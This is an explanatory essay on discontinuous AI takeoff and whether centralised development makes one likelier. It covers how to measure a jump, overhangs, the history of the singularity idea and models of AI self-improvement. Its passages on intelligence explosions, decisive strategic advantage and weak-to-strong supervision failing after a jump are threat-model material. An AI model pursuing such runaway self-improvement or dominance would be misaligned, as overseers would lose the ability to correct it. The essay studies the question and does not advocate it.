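# Discontinuous AI takeoff and whether centralised development makes it more likely

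## What is a discontinuous takeoff, and what counts as centralised development?

A discontinuous AI takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to something far beyond it, with a jump along the way that brings as much progress at once as previously took many years. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. They also use the same terms differently, so two people can argue about a "fast takeoff" when one means a short takeoff and the other a sudden one. Proposals to "centralise" AI development are also ambiguous, since the word may mean merging companies, putting a government in charge, or keeping outsiders out.

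### AGI, superintelligence and the stretch between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people, though other definitions are in use. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten mental abilities worth ten points each. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition.

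Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. A program that beats everyone at Go and can do nothing else does not qualify. Definitions of this term also vary in how much they require. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), define it as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

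Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its length depends on how forecasters define both levels. A forecaster who measures from the level of the median person to that of a collective of ten thousand experts will report a longer takeoff than one who measures from skilled professionals to the best individual, even if they expect the same events. Takeoff is also unlikely to have a clear start date. Current systems already outdo people at many tasks and lag at others, so the first AGI will be superhuman in many respects.

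An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as years of advances compressed into months or less, and acknowledge that nobody has yet defined the term precisely enough to measure. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a cause of rapid progress, while "takeoff" refers to a period, and a takeoff could in principle happen without an intelligence explosion. The related word "singularity" can mean a point beyond which humans can't predict technological change, as in futurism, or a point where a quantity goes to infinity at a finite time, as in mathematics. Most people who apply the word to AI mean the futurist sense.

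### Fast is one thing, sudden is another

A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or a few years, and discontinuous if it contains a jump. It can have either property, both or neither, which we can illustrate with a made-up index of AI ability. AGI scores 100 points on this index and superintelligence scores 300, and the index rose by 10 points in the last year before AGI.

| Takeoff | What happens after AGI | Time to reach 300 | Jump |
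|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | The index keeps rising 10 points a year | 20 years | None |
| Slow with a jump | It rises 10 points a year, except for one night when it gains 50 | 15 years | 5 years |
| Fast and smooth | Yearly gains keep doubling, as they had for years before AGI | About 3½ years | None |
| Fast with a jump | After years of steady 10-point gains, it gains 200 points in a week | 1 week | About 20 years |

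People most often misclassify takeoffs that are fast but smooth. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, adds that takeoff could last less than a year without any discontinuity.

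The research group AI Impacts points out in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each advance speeds up the next, is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step comes only a little faster than the one before. If the loop ran fast enough, though, people living through it might not notice the difference. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth (2021) treat whether there will be an intelligence explosion and whether there will be a discontinuity as separate questions, and allow all four combinations of answers.

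Older usage adds to the confusion. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, and called a takeoff of months or years "moderate". The *Takeoff* chapter of an online textbook by the French safety centre CeSIA calls a takeoff of that length "slow". A three-year takeoff is therefore fast by the definition used here, moderate by Bostrom's and slow by the textbook's.

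### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump as the number of years of past progress that arrived at once. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

jump in years = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years that actually passed

The size of a jump is the number of years the gain would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it actually took. If a measure has risen 10 units a year and then gains 50 almost instantly, the jump is five years. In AI Impacts' own illustration, a measure rises 2 units a year and is then 200 units higher at the next reading, five years later. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

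Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up to the old trend doesn't count as a jump. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in an afternoon, the jump is zero.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it exceeds that. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result departs from it. The 10-year minimum suits bridges and ships better than it suits AI. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a person seconds, but by 2026 they were completing tasks that take experts hours to days. An overnight jump of five years at that pace would be enormous, yet too small to count as moderate.

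The calculation also involves choosing a trend to fit to the earlier data, and that choice can determine whether a jump appears. Warships built for the Royal Navy between 1637 and 1876 show eleven jumps in tonnage if the trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. Similarly, the fast and smooth takeoff in the table would count as a jump if the analyst drew a straight line through the last few readings, but not if the analyst had noticed the doubling.

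### Which measure, and who is reading it

Suppose an AI system makes errors on 20 per cent of the steps in a long task, and that this rate falls smoothly, halving every year to 10 per cent and then to 5. If the same system is scored on whether it finishes a fifty-step task without a single error, its pass rate rises from almost nothing to 0.5 per cent in the first year, and to nearly 8 per cent in the second. At the first year's pace, the second year's gain would have taken about fourteen years, so a straight-line extrapolation counts it as a jump of thirteen years. Training loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text during training, resembles the error rate because it averages over a vast number of small predictions, while a test that gives no credit for being nearly right resembles the pass rate.

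Averages can also hide a jump. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent in 2025, a rise of roughly 15 points a year. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. If one invention had then raised that score to its full ten points overnight, the total would have risen by about eight months' worth of progress. On a test of memory alone, the same invention would have taken the score from zero to the maximum, with no earlier rate of progress to compare the jump against. AI Impacts excludes such first appearances because every new thing goes from zero to one at some point.

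Takeoff speed can also be measured by economic output. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Statisticians already collect the data this definition needs, but output can lag well behind ability, since how quickly AI changes an industry depends on bottlenecks and on decisions about where to use it. Davidson therefore separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact.

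AI Impacts also suggests that measures of value should jump less than technical ones. It imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass a certain speed. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times the cost of an ordinary gun to reach that speed early, so bullet speed might jump while usefulness per pound spent hardly changed. The argument is theoretical, though AI Impacts gives nuclear weapons as one case that seems to fit. If it holds for AI, a jump in a laboratory's test results need not mean a jump in what customers get for their money.

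Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on whether the observer is inside or outside the company. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside seeing it. Suppose outsiders have always seen a laboratory gain 10 points a year. It then stops publishing, and its rate of progress starts doubling every year. Three years later it releases a system about 100 points better than the last one. Outsiders calculate that it made ten years of progress in three, a jump of seven years. Staff who measured progress every month saw each month's gain come in about 6 per cent larger than the previous one and never saw a jump. If the laboratory had continued at 10 points a year in secret, outsiders who allowed for the three years would have found no jump either.

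### Overhang

One possible cause of a real jump is an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that somebody could exploit all at once. (Computing power, or "compute", is what developers need to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas.) In a hardware overhang, chips improve and accumulate for years while the software for AGI is still missing. When a team completes that software, the world already has enough chips to run a great many copies of it, or to run it at very high speed, without anyone having to build new factories first. CeSIA also describes a data overhang, in which the training data exists and only the algorithms able to learn from it are missing.

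AI Impacts doubts that copying software onto existing hardware can cause a jump in capability by itself. Someone who writes a better audio player can put it on every computer within days, but this doesn't deliver a decade of progress at once, because those computers were already running a slightly worse player. The same would hold for AGI if a slightly worse AI were already running on all the available chips. On this view, a hardware overhang amplifies a jump in software but cannot create one. The argument depends on whether near-AGI systems will already be using the available hardware, which is an empirical question.

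### Four things that "centralised" can mean

Centralised development means that one or very few projects build frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, and hold most of the compute, talent and knowledge. Discussions of it tend to conflate four separate quantities.

Centralisation can be measured by the number of projects or by the leader's share of compute, and the two measures can rank the same cases differently. Ten companies, one of which owns 60 per cent of the chips, are less centralised than two companies with half each by the first measure, but more centralised by the second. The leader's share probably matters more for how far ahead a leader can get.

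State control varies independently of both. A government can direct or license several competing firms without merging them, and a single dominant company may answer to no government in particular. Secrecy is also independent, since several rivals can all conceal their best systems and a single joint laboratory could publish everything, as CERN, the European particle physics centre, does with its results. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It combined a single dominant effort with state control and tight secrecy, which may be why people often discuss these together.

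All four describe how people organise the work before a takeoff. Who ends up ahead is a separate question, which CeSIA calls polarity. The outcome is unipolar if one system or organisation gains a decisive lead, and multipolar if several advance together. Martin and Eth distinguish two routes to a unipolar world. In one, most of the world's research effort goes into a single project from the start. In the other, many projects compete, and the first to reach a discontinuity suddenly pulls ahead of the rest. In the second route the discontinuity causes the concentration, so finding the two together would not show that concentration causes discontinuities.

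Some definitions of a discontinuity require a single leader. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table of well-known positions, uses the term to mean that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined. A discontinuity measured in years of progress need not involve a single leader, since several laboratories might make the same leap within weeks of each other. AI Impacts thinks a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, arguably requires some large discontinuity. However, the comparison table lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting such an advantage without a discontinuity.

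### Why a jump would matter

Any fast takeoff shortens the time that governments and developers have to respond. For example, Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of a virus and of its vaccine equally, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. After a discontinuous jump, experience with earlier systems may also stop being a guide to new ones. When users find a way to trick today's language models into ignoring their safety rules, developers patch the next version. This approach relies on the next version being similar to the last. *Takes on takeoff*, a researcher's list of reasons to care about discontinuities, includes safety techniques that work before the jump and fail after it, a false sense of security in the meantime, and little or no time between the first alarming incident and a catastrophe. Methods that use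 one AI system to supervise a slightly smarter one would suffer most, because a jump would widen the gap in ability between them.

How much people can control this danger depends on two questions. The first is whether concentrating AI development in one or a few projects makes a jump more likely, or only makes steady progress look like a jump from outside. The second is whether treating a jump as inevitable leads companies and governments to act in ways that help cause one.

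## Where did the idea of a singularity come from?

The idea of a technological singularity developed over about fifty years, mainly in the writings of mathematicians, engineers and science fiction authors. They used the same term, but their theories differed. Some expected machines to design better machines, while others expected a long-standing growth trend to continue. Their estimates of how long the change would take ranged from hours to decades.

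### A remembered conversation

The word "singularity" first appears in roughly this sense in an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

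Ulam gives the subject one sentence. He doesn't date the conversation, propose a mechanism or mention intelligent machines, and it isn't clear whether he or von Neumann used the word "singularity". The sentence follows von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in science, so they may have been talking about culture as much as computers. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value infinitely often. Both men knew this meaning, but Ulam doesn't say whether they had it in mind.

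*The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), presents Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words and takes it to mean that progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", which fits many other curves too. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge read the sentence more cautiously in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, without superhuman minds.

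Von Neumann came closer to the idea of a machine-driven explosion in lectures he gave in 1949, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes in a timeline of early ideas. He argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only build automata simpler than itself. Above that level, it can build more complex ones, which can do the same, and the process can become "explosive". He did not forecast when anyone would cross this threshold or how fast progress would be afterwards.

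### A population curve that reached infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They wrote partly in jest, but used real data and mathematics.

Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population, because the animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural obstacles and might therefore grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, gives their equation:

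dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k)

N is the population, dN/dt is the number of people it gains per year, a₀ is a constant, and k measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the population's size. If k is zero, the population grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, and gets very large but never becomes infinite. If k is above zero, the percentage rises with the population, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

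The three researchers fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They got a k of 0.99 and a date in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Because k is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. With 64 years to go, the next doubling takes 32 years and the one after that takes 16, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings before the 2026 date.

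The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent, and it stayed accurate for a while after publication. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday, the population was larger than the formula predicted. But for late 2016 the formula gives about 18 billion people, when roughly 7.5 billion were alive, and for late 2025 it gives 179 billion, compared with an actual population of a little over 8 billion.

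The forecast failed because population growth had begun to slow in the 1960s. Scott Alexander (2019) explains in *1960* that the curve depends on a loop in which more people produce more technology and better technology supports more people. Better technology stopped leading to more people once richer societies began having fewer children. Alexander adds that AI might restart the loop, because money could then directly buy AI systems that do research.

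Von Foerster's formula had fitted nearly two thousand years of history, but it was badly wrong within a few decades. Extrapolating from a long, smooth trend in technology carries the same risk, since a good fit doesn't guarantee that whatever produced the trend will last. His curve also shows that a mathematical singularity need not involve a jump, because its growth rate rises smoothly all the way to the final date.

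### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that most later arguments rely on. In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

Good (1962) also described how engineers might get that far. He thought the main difficulty might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because the human form had taken only about a million years to evolve. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. The builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected "an explosive development in science".

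The step from baby to Newton gives a reason to expect sudden progress even without self-improvement. If an exceptional person's mind costs only slightly more to build than an ordinary person's, a builder with a steadily growing budget will spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it quickly. There would be no jump in spending or engineering effort, but someone who judged the machine by which people it could outthink would see one.

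The best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good argues that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

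Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that some collections of quotations leave out. He still favoured building it, and he opens the essay by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

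Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because it shows that each machine could design a better successor but not how much better, or how long the work would take. If the first successor is 10 points better and each later gain is half the one before, the improvements continue for ever but never add up to more than 20 points.

Good's definition also means that his explosion starts from a very high level. A machine that far surpasses everyone at everything is already a superintelligence, so by the definitions used here the takeoff would be over before the explosion began. The 1965 argument therefore leaves open whether progress to that level would be smooth. The 1962 sketch starts lower, with a machine that has only the potential of an exceptional human.

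### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, made "singularity" the usual name for this idea. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces the term in print to an opinion piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole, because the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". He was partly complaining as a novelist that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back and keep the world intelligible.

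The comparison is about what people can know and has little to do with speed. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary quotes, Vinge said that he had first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He reasoned there that once the creative drive no longer came from humans, the results would be in some sense unknowable. He thought von Neumann's notion was similar but left out the fundamental cause, technology creating something smarter than people.

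His 1993 essay, written for a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored, sets the idea out in full. It describes four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
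- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computers. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

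Vernor Vinge used evolution to explain why progress would speed up once minds more intelligent than humans existed. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each change in the real world over generations. Humans can imagine the consequences of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. A mind that could run such simulations much faster would have a similar advantage over humans, and could use it to create still more intelligent minds in even less time.

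Vinge gives several answers in the same essay about how sudden the singularity would be. He writes that developments people expected to take a million years would probably happen within the next century. He also writes that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", and asks what the world would look like a day or two after the event. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might only have been adjusting a few settings on a program whose earlier versions did nothing interesting.

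One passage contains a more specific reason to expect a jump. Vinge thought that writing the software for a mind would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. Later writers called this a hardware overhang. Vinge raised the point to explain why critics of AI would keep looking right for some time, and didn't conclude from it that the takeoff would be abrupt.

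Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent one running at high speed. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind, which he illustrated by asking whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Ordinary improvements in chips could gradually speed up a program and so produce the weak kind, but the strong kind might need new designs.

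Vinge also took seriously the possibility that a singularity would never happen. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another minority thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, the first gap would take about 15 years to close and the second about 50. If the larger estimate was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers wouldn't be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. But he thought that if a singularity was possible at all, competition would make it unavoidable.

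### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and no takeoff

Vinge later became more careful about both prediction and speed. In a 1995 magazine interview archived by Elon University, he still called events beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". But in *Singularity*, a mailing-list discussion, Vinge (1998) claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been pressing him on the point, accepted the weaker wording and replied that the central issue was now timing.

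In the same message, Vinge sorted the possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and no singularity. He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked a "very hard takeoff" among large numbers of small, connected computers first. His second was a future with no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. The gentler routes tied for third.

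Vinge (2005) defined soft and hard takeoffs in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff happens in perhaps less than 100 hours and "without obvious precursors". His definition of a hard takeoff therefore combines short duration with lack of warning. A three-year takeoff along a smooth curve would be soft for Vinge, though it counts as fast by the definition used here. His two categories also don't cover a takeoff that lasts a decade and includes one sudden leap.

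Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an earthquake or an avalanche. He imagined it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of a military arms race. As a remedy, he suggested encouraging public research on enhancing human intelligence, which might not slow the transition but could help people keep up with it.

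The talk also includes a half-serious law for a world without a singularity. The maximum effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described a world without a singularity. In this scenario, ever larger software projects fail in ever more spectacular ways. Customers see no point in buying faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and computing stagnates even though the laws of physics would allow further progress. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around nursing homes and asking where the singularity was.

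From there, Vinge sketched three longer-term futures without a singularity. In one, a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War ends in catastrophe. In another, a smaller and wealthier population enjoys a long golden age. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, reports that Vinge thought the third the most probable of these. He still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe.

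### Moravec, Kurzweil and smooth acceleration

Vinge listed the roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil as writers who expected a soft takeoff. Both started from long-run trends in computer hardware.

Moravec compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain and projected the trend forward to estimate when machines would catch up. In *Mind Children* (1988) he expected the necessary computing power to exist before 2010. Ten years later he predicted human-level AI by about 2040 and machines far beyond that level by 2050, roughly a decade later. The revision shows how uncertain the method's dates are, since a different estimate of what the brain does, or of what computers must do to match it, can shift them by decades.

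Kurzweil extended this kind of projection to technology as a whole. He argues that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short statements by scientists and thinkers, he gave computers as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers have used computers to work out many details of the next design.

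Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book, puts this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that the resources people devote to computing, N, are themselves growing exponentially, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and power, and the solution becomes

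W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps getting shorter instead of staying fixed. By Kurzweil's count, computer power doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. On the curve he fitted to a century of data, the doubling time falls gradually from about eleven months in 2023 to about eight months in 2049.

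Kurzweil's appendix shows that under slightly different assumptions, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. This happens if its growth rate is proportional to its square, or to any power above the first. Von Foerster's population curve, with its k of almost exactly 1, is very nearly the squared case. Kurzweil rejected this outcome because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and because the historical data matched a double exponential.

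He defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. This is not a mathematical singularity, because growth rates will "still be finite". But he writes that they will be so extreme that they appear to tear the fabric of history, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves with technology.

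Kurzweil illustrates the point with a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1 per cent of the water and leaves for a holiday. The pads double every few days, and after seven doublings they cover the whole lake. The owner comes home to what looks like a sudden disaster, though the pads doubled at the same rate throughout.

The size of a jump in progress depends on the trend an observer expects, as Kurzweil's figures for the whole century show. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (He seems to have counted each decade at its final speed. A continuous calculation gives about 15,000.) By AI Impacts' formula, 20,000 years of progress in 100 would be a jump of 19,900 years for someone who expected the rate of 2000 to continue, but no jump at all for someone who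 expected Kurzweil's curve.

Kurzweil attached two dates to the law. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of such forecasts, quotes him as expecting AI to do everything that any human can do by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines, which he calls the singularity. The appendix gives a matching hardware timetable, in which $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the entire human race around 2049. He kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

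If the takeoff runs from the first date to the second, it lasts sixteen years and is neither fast nor discontinuous by the definitions used here, even though Kurzweil is probably the best-known writer on the singularity. His curve has the same weakness as von Foerster's. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil treats the exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. But the trend will last only as long as the assumptions behind it hold, including that a given amount of computing power will always add as much new knowledge as it did before.

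### Three schools under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided singularity writers into three schools. He attributed to each a core claim and a more ambitious "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
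| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than new gadgets alone could | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict what they will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon school would object that nobody can predict what such minds will do. The intelligence explosion school would object that these minds would improve chips much faster than human engineers have, so the old trend would no longer apply.

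Only the third of these strong claims points towards a jump. The first rules one out, since it requires smooth curves. The second is about prediction, and the future could become incomprehensible over fifty years or overnight. Individual writers don't always fit their school. Yudkowsky lists Vinge as an advocate of the event horizon school, yet in 1998 Vinge had ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. People still mix the schools today. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

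Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on whether each event triggers more or less than one other on average. If each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9 further improvements, a single improvement produces about ten in total, including itself, before the process dies out. If the figure is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. A small change in this number can therefore make the difference between a brief burst of progress and a runaway process, a view Yudkowsky later defended in a 2008 debate with Hanson. Neither Yudkowsky nor Good had measured the number for AI, though the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already put a version of the loop into equations in 1985.

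## When does AI that improves AI produce runaway growth?

AI that improves AI produces runaway growth if each gain speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Solomonoff's 1985 model leaves out the slowing. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) describes the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Engineers have been doubling the speed of computers at a steady pace when AI programs take over their work. The programs' first doubling takes two years. They then run on machines that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, by which time computers in the model are infinitely fast.

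Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. A model of this kind is useful if it fits a long stretch of growth before physical limits interrupt it, just as an exponential curve fits the early growth of bacteria in a dish. The outcome depends on how quickly the intervals shrink. If every doubling took two years, growth would be only exponential, but if each took just 1 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 200 years.

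### The standard equation

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given chip can do, and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

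λ (lambda) measures the benefit of adding researchers at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 50 per cent more, because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve afterwards. A laboratory with a fixed human staff would therefore slow down for ever, and could keep up its pace only by hiring.

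Full automation changes this, because better software then means more researchers. If C is the compute available for running them, the amount of AI labour is L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Merging projects might bring extra compute, which would raise the growth rate through C^λ but wouldn't change whether λ is larger than β. Solomonoff's series is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find.

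Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain r in terms of doublings. If doubling the research input eventually doubles software quality, r is 1, and if it quadruples quality, r is 2. When r is above 1, doubling the AI workforce more than doubles software quality, which more than doubles the workforce again.

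Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead. Both measures cross 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. From here on, r means the ratio.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes six months. Small changes in λ then lead to very different futures:

| λ | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
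|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 7.0 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 5.0 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 19% shorter | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |

Even with r above 1, progress may not speed up dramatically. In the third row, progress becomes ten times faster than at the start only after software has improved ten-billion-fold, which takes nearly seven years. In the fourth row, a 2,000-fold improvement is enough. There must be some limit to how much software can improve, and if that limit is below ten-billion-fold, the third row will reach it before progress is ten times faster.

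### When improvement comes in rounds

In the standard equation, improvement is continuous, and each instant's gain feeds into the next. In practice, a laboratory designs and trains a model before using it to develop the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time and argues that it matters more than the size of the gains.

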